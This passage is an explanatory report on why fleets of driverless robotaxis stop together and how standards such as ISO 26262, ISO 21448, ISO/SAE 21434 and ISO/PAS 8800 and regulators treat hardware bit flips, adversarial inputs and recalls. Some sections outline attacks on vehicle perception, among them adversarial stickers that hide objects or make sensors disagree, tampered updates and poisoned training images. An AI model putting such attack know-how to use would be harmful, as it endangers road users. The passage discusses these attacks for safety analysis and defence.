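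Official sources support the general complaint. San Francisco officials warned in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a presentation to the state regulator, that increasing interference from driverless cars would undermine already stretched fire and medical services.

A larger test came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reports in its summary of a later city hearing that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That seems to be the number of stops rather than cars, since The Voice of San Francisco gives 1,593 stoppages and just over 800 robotaxis in the affected area. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

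Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power outage, but so many requests came in at once that some cars had to wait for an answer, even though they had not broken down. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the assistants can only advise and do not take control of the car. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software.

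Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, and a small increase in their workload can leave many more cars stationary. Suppose that 800 cars each need help after every ten minutes of driving and stand still until they get it. If all 70 assistants are on duty and each answer takes one minute, a car waits less than half a minute for its turn, and about 100 cars are stationary at any moment. If each answer takes two minutes, the wait grows to about 11 minutes, and 450 cars are stationary. Apart from the number of assistants, the figures in this example are invented. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many operators it has for each car or how long its cars blocked traffic.

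The city's emergency staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and police blamed a "system failure", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). According to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a programmed stop on the spot. This explanation is unconfirmed. Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

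According to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours before traffic police arrived to help. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that China then suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles. China resumed issuing them in July.

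Some Waymo cars in San Francisco later ran out of charge over the Fourth of July holiday and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, Waymo paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

| Incident | What stopped the cars | Type of cause |
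|---|---|---|
| North Beach, 2023 | The survey gives no cause | Unclear |
| Austin, 2024 | Severe weather | Difficult conditions |
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Dark traffic lights and slow remote answers | Confusion |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | System failure, possibly a lost connection | Technical fault |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Empty batteries | Poor planning or unexpected delays |
| San Francisco, November 2026 | Flooded streets | Difficult conditions |

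None of these reports attributes a stop to a bit flip or an adversarial input. The cause matters because it determines what can get the cars moving again. A car that stops because its software can't resolve a situation usually still has working sensors and computers, so a remote assistant's answer may get it moving. A technical fault can disable the car and cut its link to the assistant.

### How one cause can stop a whole fleet

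Random hardware faults rarely stop many cars together. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops unexpectedly once every 1,000 hours on average, independently of the others, the fleet has an average of one such stop an hour. Ten or more in the same hour would happen by chance about once in a thousand years. When ten cars stop together, as in North Beach, the stops almost certainly share a cause.

Cars in a fleet share many things that can fail, including software, neural network weights, maps, mobile networks and remote staff. For example, if a fault corrupted the weight file before the company sent it out, every car would load the same wrong weights. A checksum calculated from the damaged file would match on every car, so to find the error the company would need a checksum from before the damage or a test of how the network behaves with those weights. Sending each update to a few cars first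 limits the number that can fail together.

An attacker could exploit the same dependence by tampering with an update or jamming the mobile network. A printed pattern beside a busy road could also affect every passing car. If the pattern makes two sensors disagree, and the cars are designed to stop when that happens, the attacker can block the road without causing a collision. Making the cars more sensitive to disagreement protects each one better against a hidden obstacle but makes this attack easier.

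Stopped cars can also trap one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the blackout. The operator may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if its software handles each car separately. Smith also points out that a power cut could disable wireless communications, leaving remote assistants unable to help.

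A car that can pull over to the kerb using only its own computer is less exposed to such failures. According to ifeng, China's draft safety standard requires the car to handle a lost connection itself, without relying on remote staff.

### Who decides when the car moves again?

A car that has reached a minimal risk condition still has to leave it. Kröger and Brettin sort nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) into three groups because the right next step depends on the cause.

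The largest group covers problems within the car's operational design domain, including accidents, hardware faults, software errors, lost radio connections, fog banks and roadworks. In the second group, the car reaches the limits of that domain, for instance because its sensors no longer provide reliable information. The third covers events that the designers did not expect or allow for, including misbehaving passengers. A corrupted weight belongs in the first group. An adversarial sticker is harder to place, since it could count as incorrect signage or as an unexpected event.

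Once a car has stopped, a remote operator has three options: leave it where it is, return it to traffic, or "limp" it to a better place. A car stopped in a motorway lane needs the most urgent attention because traffic approaches fast. A car on the hard shoulder is usually safer staying there, even if it could drive again, because rejoining fast traffic is dangerous. City traffic is slower, so the operator may have more time to decide.

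Moving a damaged car has its own risks. The remote operator's connection may drop halfway, or the car may swerve into the next lane and end up in a worse position. Other drivers may have started to pass it, assuming it will stay still. Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options.

The operator must make this choice mainly with information from the stopped car. If a flipped bit in a weight has corrupted the list of detected objects, the camera images are probably still sound, and the operator can see the pedestrian that the network missed. But if the camera or the connection has failed, the operator may know less than a passer-by. Kröger and Brettin also expect human errors, because operators may spend long periods with little to do and then have to help several vehicles at once.

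Existing rules leave much of this open. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle that has stopped may move again only after its own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Under German rules, the operator either approves a manoeuvre that the car proposes or suggests another one. In Switzerland, if the driving system cannot move the car, only a driver at the scene may do so. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements for what to do if the cause remains, or if the car has lost only part of its capability, such as a spare power supply.

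To explore these cases, they worked through five of the reasons in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. In most cases the car could stop as planned, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. These results rest on expert judgement, not vehicle tests. They studied only private cars, and note that a hard shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from a fleet.

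### What would a self-test have to show?

It is hard to confirm that the cause of a corrupted computation is gone, because a worn chip may work correctly for hours between errors. But a stopped car has time to run checks that it may have to skip while moving.

The vehicle can reload any damaged weights and reprocess the saved sensor data on both the main computer and the backup. If both agree on a result that differs from the original, the error is probably gone. If both repeat the original result, a person should look at the images.

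The car should also run the built-in tests of its chips, but passing them leaves some doubt. Suppose that 10% of such alarms come from a permanent defect and that the tests catch 90% of defects. Among the cars that pass, the share with a defect is

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 1.1%

If the tests catch only half of all defects, the share is 5.3%. Low coverage is a realistic concern because a chip that made errors when hot may pass once it has cooled at the roadside.

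The acceptable level of doubt depends on what the car will do next. A 1% chance that a chip is defective may be tolerable for a short move to the kerb at walking pace, with an independent obstacle detector ready to brake, but it would be hard to justify for another day of carrying passengers. After a second unexplained alarm, the car should probably come out of service, even if it passes every test again.

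The computer was apparently working in the Cruise crash, so no test of it would have been enough. Koopman wants a car that has been in a collision to stay still until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it.

### The case for stopping anyway

A stationary car cannot run anyone over, even if it has failed to detect them, and it has more time to check an alarm or wait for help. Blocking the road usually delays other people by a few minutes, whereas a collision can kill them. No injuries were reported in Wuhan when about 100 cars stopped in the road. The Cruise crash also supports stopping, since the pedestrian would have been hurt less if the car had stayed where it first stopped.

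The argument for stopping is strongest on slow streets, for a single car and a short stop. It is weaker on a motorway, because stopping removes only the car's own speed. A vehicle that approaches at 25 m/s and fails to brake still hits the stopped car at 25 m/s. Braking can also cause a crash. Cruise acknowledged in a later recall (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*) that unexpected braking could increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

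Stopping is also the wrong response when blocking the road threatens someone's life. The car cannot measure the harm to a patient whose ambulance is stuck two streets away, so a calculation based only on nearby road users will underestimate the risk of stopping. Smith has proposed a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a robotaxi may not qualify as Level 4 if it just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Level 3, at which a person must be ready to take over, would arguably fit better.

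The balance also changes when many cars stop at once, though stopping may still look like the safest choice for each one. A hundred cars that each block a lane for two hours cause as many minutes of obstruction as 1,200 separate ten-minute stops. The real effect is probably worse, because cars that stop together can also block the detours and keep recovery crews from reaching them.

An operator can avoid some of this harm by withdrawing its cars before they get stuck. During the blackout, Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. That worked only because the cars could still receive instructions and perceive the road well enough to park.

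## What do standards and regulators require?

The main safety standards for road vehicles divide failures by cause. ISO 26262 covers hardware faults, ISO 21448 covers systems that misjudge the road although nothing has broken, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI. ISO 26262 clearly applies if a particle flips a bit in a stored weight, but a sticker that makes the network misread a stop sign falls partly under each of the other three. All four are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Binding rules differ mainly in timing. The EU requires evidence before a vehicle goes on sale, while under US federal law manufacturers certify their own vehicles and recall them if something goes wrong.

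### Hardware faults: ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, engineers start with what the vehicle could do wrong, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. They rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3), which is how easily a driver could prevent the harm. The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Level D requires S3, E4 and C3, and each step down in any rating lowers the level by one. A robotaxi has no driver to step in, so its hazards usually rate C3.

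For a level D hazard, the manufacturer must show that at most 1% of hardware failures can cause the hazard directly, and that the remaining dangerous failures occur at a rate below 10 FIT. For example, if a chip's dangerous faults occur at 900 FIT and its safeguards catch 99% of them, 9 FIT remain.

A single flipped bit that an error-correcting code repairs doesn't count towards the limit. A double flip that the code only detects is also acceptable, provided the car reaches a safe state in time. A triple flip that the code miscorrects to a wrong value counts if it can cause the hazard.

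*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) points out that ISO 26262 does not mention neural networks. The manufacturer therefore has to work out which bit flips in the network's weights are dangerous, for instance by fault injection. Adversarial stickers are outside the standard's scope because the hardware works as designed.

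### What a limit of 10 FIT allows

A million vehicles that each drive an hour a day cover 365 million hours a year. At exactly 10 FIT, the expected number of failures is

365,000,000 × 10 / 1,000,000,000 = 3.65 a year

A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 20 hours a day, would have one such failure about every four and a half years.

Li and colleagues applied the limit to the whole driving chip in their 2017 study. In the standard, the limit covers all the hardware involved in preventing a given hazard, including sensors and power supplies, so the chip's share is smaller. For level B, where some designs place perception, the corresponding value is 100 FIT, or about 37 failures a year in the same million vehicles.

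The figure includes only the transient and permanent faults that could cause the hazard despite the safeguards. It excludes software bugs, ordinary network errors and attacks. It is not a crash rate, since a car that briefly can't detect pedestrians may not encounter any during that time.

No comparable figure exists for adversarial inputs, because their frequency depends on what people choose to do and researchers have no confirmed attacks on public roads from which to calculate a rate. Particles strike at a fairly steady rate and hit bits at random, but a sticker at a busy junction could mislead hundreds of cars in one day and none after somebody removes it. A newly published attack method could also make any estimate out of date.

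### Errors without a fault: ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard's model of how a working system can become dangerous. A triggering condition exposes a weakness in the system, and the weakness produces a wrong output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour.

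In the Bosch researchers' example, an adversarial patch hides a stop sign. The patch is the triggering condition, and the network's sensitivity to small changes is the weakness. A new kind of stop sign missing from the training data could cause the same wrong output. The two cases need different remedies, so recording only that the network missed a sign isn't enough. If the network mistakes the new sign for another that requires stopping, the output is wrong but the car still stops.

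The manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations nobody has anticipated. It also has to keep monitoring vehicles on the road, since traffic changes. Abrecht and colleagues cite electric scooters as an example, which many older sets of training images do not contain.

However, the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. It therefore covers the network's vulnerability to an adversarial patch, but not who might put one up or how easily they could do it.

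### Attacks: ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 requires a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers list what an attacker could damage, describe how an attack would work, and rate its impact and feasibility. An attack is more feasible if it needs less time, expertise, inside knowledge, access or equipment. The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

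This method doesn't require an estimate of how often an event occurs, so it can be applied to adversarial stickers. But it sets no passing threshold, such as the share of adversarial patches that a network must withstand. It covers a flipped bit in a network's weights only if someone caused the flip deliberately, as in the GPUHammer experiment.

### AI in road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers wrong outputs from AI components, whether they come from the network itself, a development error or a random hardware fault. The manufacturer needs an evidence-backed argument that the component is safe enough for its task. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive of these standards on the risks of machine learning. It recommends redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data, but sets no general limit on wrong outputs.

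| Standard | Flipped weight | Adversarial sticker |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Covered | Not covered |
| ISO 21448 | Not covered | Covers the network's weakness |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Covered if an attacker caused it | Covered as a threat |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Covered, together with ISO 26262 | Covered as a lack of robustness |

### One perception system under two standards

Pavlitska and colleagues assessed a camera-based perception system for a vehicle at Level 3 or above, using the hazard ratings of ISO 26262 and the threat ratings of ISO/SAE 21434. They examined five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to new situations, heavy computing needs, decisions that are hard to explain, implausible outputs and a lack of robustness.

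Under ISO 26262, they gave adversarial misclassification the worst controllability rating, C3, because a Level 4 car cannot fall back on a driver. This stretches the standard, which is about malfunctions. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they considered a sticker that makes the network report an empty road where there is a vehicle:

| Threat | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker hides a vehicle | Medium, because the attacker must get close | High |
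| Manipulated images in the training data | High | High |
| Rapidly changing scenes slow perception | Medium | Medium |
| Delayed outputs affect planning | Low | Low |

They recommend adversarial training and physical robustness tests against the sticker, but would accept the risk from delayed outputs and monitor it. Rating that risk as acceptable looks optimistic because latency attacks have caused crashes in simulators, although those attacks need conditions that may be hard to achieve on a street.

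The ratings are also based on different assumptions about the driver. Implausible outputs received the milder controllability rating C2 because a driver might regain control, which is impossible in an empty robotaxi. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data. The assessment can help decide what to investigate first, but it can't show that the risk is low enough. It also doesn't rate random bit flips, because they are not a weakness of the network itself.

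### A safety case for soft errors

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a paper from Intel and the University of British Columbia, gives an example for bit flips in image networks. Its main claim is that the system is "sufficiently safe" despite these errors. Three narrower claims support it: the system detects dangerous errors, corrects them or limits their effect, and does not make the remaining errors more severe.

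They express the risk from each type of fault as

risk = P_failure × [(1 − P_detection) + (1 − P_mitigation)] × severity

If detection and mitigation each work 99% of the time, the term in square brackets is 0.02. A bit-flip rate of 500 FIT would then leave a residual rate of 10 FIT. The formula is approximate because it counts a fault twice if both detection and mitigation fail, but the error is small when both work well.

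The researchers flipped bits in three networks and tested five ways of limiting the activations. The table compares two of these methods, Ranger's clipping and replacing excessive values with zero. It shows how often one flip in a weight's sign or exponent bits silently changed a correct answer.

| Network | No protection | Ranger | Replaced with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.7% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
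| VGG-16 | 11.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet | 10.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% |

The evidence for the claim about severity came from tests on traffic-camera images. Without protection, flipping one bit in a weight caused dangerous confusions, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car, in 2.8% of cases. Ranger reduced this to 0.3%, and replacing excessive values with zero reduced it to 0.0%.

The argument holds only under its stated assumptions, which include a known soft-error rate, a definition of "sufficiently safe", and simulated bit flips that resemble real ones. It also assumes a number format with eight exponent bits, which rules out the 8-bit integers that many accelerators use. When the system detects an error it cannot correct, it needs a fallback or time to repeat the calculation. A car's safety case would therefore need a separate argument that the fallback works.

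There is also little evidence on false alarms. The limits raised no false alarms on the undamaged test images, but each test set had only 1,000 or 1,100 images, about half a minute of video at 30 frames a second.

The same structure could not produce a risk figure for adversarial stickers, because nobody can supply a value for P_failure. A manufacturer could still argue that a sticker of a certain size rarely fools the network, and that another sensor would prevent a collision if it did.

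### Approval before sale: the UN, the EU and China

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It adopted two texts because countries regulate cars differently. The global technical regulation is a model that each country can adapt to its own law. The UN Regulation is for countries that approve vehicles in advance and recognise one another's approvals. The United States and China take part only in the agreement behind the global technical regulation.

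UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also show that their simulations are credible, monitor vehicles in use and install a recorder for safety-relevant data. The recorder could help investigators find evidence of a flipped bit or an adversarial sticker, but only if it keeps enough of the original sensor data.

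Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, treats the safety case as central. The draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but set no numerical performance limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

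Test drives alone could not prove that a system meets a limit of 10 FIT. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or nearly 14 years for 3,000 robotaxis that drive 20 hours a day. An authority therefore has to rely largely on analysis and fault injection, and judge whether the assumptions behind these methods are sound.

An amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) concerns the manufacturer's description of how the system responds to failures. The options include fallback operation, redundancy, different kinds of system and switching off automated functions. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, pointed out a gap in the draft's reporting rules. Manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a minimal risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, so a robotaxi that stopped in front of a fire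 engine might go unreported.

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, including the fallback requirements on diagnosis, braking and warning other road users. A manufacturer needs type approval, meaning an authority must examine and approve the vehicle type before sale. The 2022 regulation suggests an overall target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indication of acceptable risk. For the million vehicles in the example, that would be about 37 deaths a year from all causes. UN regulations can apply in this system as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European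 Commission, 2025). The EU's AI Act adds little directly, because it leaves cars mostly to vehicle approval law.

China is preparing a mandatory national standard. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that it will build on the global text and set more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. By late June the industry ministry had finished the draft and was seeking approval, according to Beijing Daily (2026). The standard adds common test scenarios, which should make manufacturers easier to compare than separate safety cases would. Until it takes effect, China is continuing pilot programmes that approve selected vehicles for production and use on public roads.

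### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Sidley wrote in March 2026 that the US had no federal regulation for automated driving systems comparable to the EU's. Manufacturers therefore did not have to give a federal regulator a safety case or proof of a working fallback before deployment, though states can set their own conditions.

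NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, asked for comments on the global text and on how it might relate to future US action. The text does not automatically change US law, and Sidley expected that the US would almost certainly not adopt it as a regulation. One obstacle is that federal safety standards must be specific and objective, but a safety case depends on judgement. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

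Federal oversight therefore relies heavily on incident reports and recalls after deployment. Companies must report certain incidents, and NHTSA has applied to renew that requirement for three years in a simplified form. If a vehicle or its software has a safety defect, the company must recall it, as Cruise did in 2023. A robotaxi recall can be a software update that needs no visit to a workshop.

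Self-certification lets companies release improvements quickly, but a defect may reach the public before a regulator has seen any evidence. Advance approval can help a regulator find a missing safeguard earlier. It works less well for defects introduced by later updates, unless the regulator examines those updates too.

### Did Waymo's school-bus remedy work?

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how regulators check a remedy after deployment, although the cause was a software change rather than a hardware fault or an attack. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that an August 2025 software release had changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but drove on because their software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

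Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, later wrote to the company about a letter that listed 19 incidents in Austin, and asked whether Waymo had a fix and planned a recall.

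The company filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 driving systems. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the defect. Every car already had the update by then, so the recall did not change the cars, but it put the defect and the promised remedy on record, where NHTSA could check them.

More incidents followed, and the NTSB is investigating two from January 2026, both involving Austin school buses. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the remedy.

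Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This may mean later updates helped, but a car can pass a bus without being cited. The query is still open, and the later incidents could have a different cause from the original defect.

NHTSA could spot this problem because many cars shared the same software and repeated the same visible mistake. A random bit flip would be much harder to find this way. At 10 FIT, a fleet the size of Waymo's would have one dangerous hardware failure every few years, too rarely to form a pattern. A sticker attack might also happen only once. For both, regulators would depend more on the evidence a manufacturer collects before deployment and on the data a car saves when something goes wrong.
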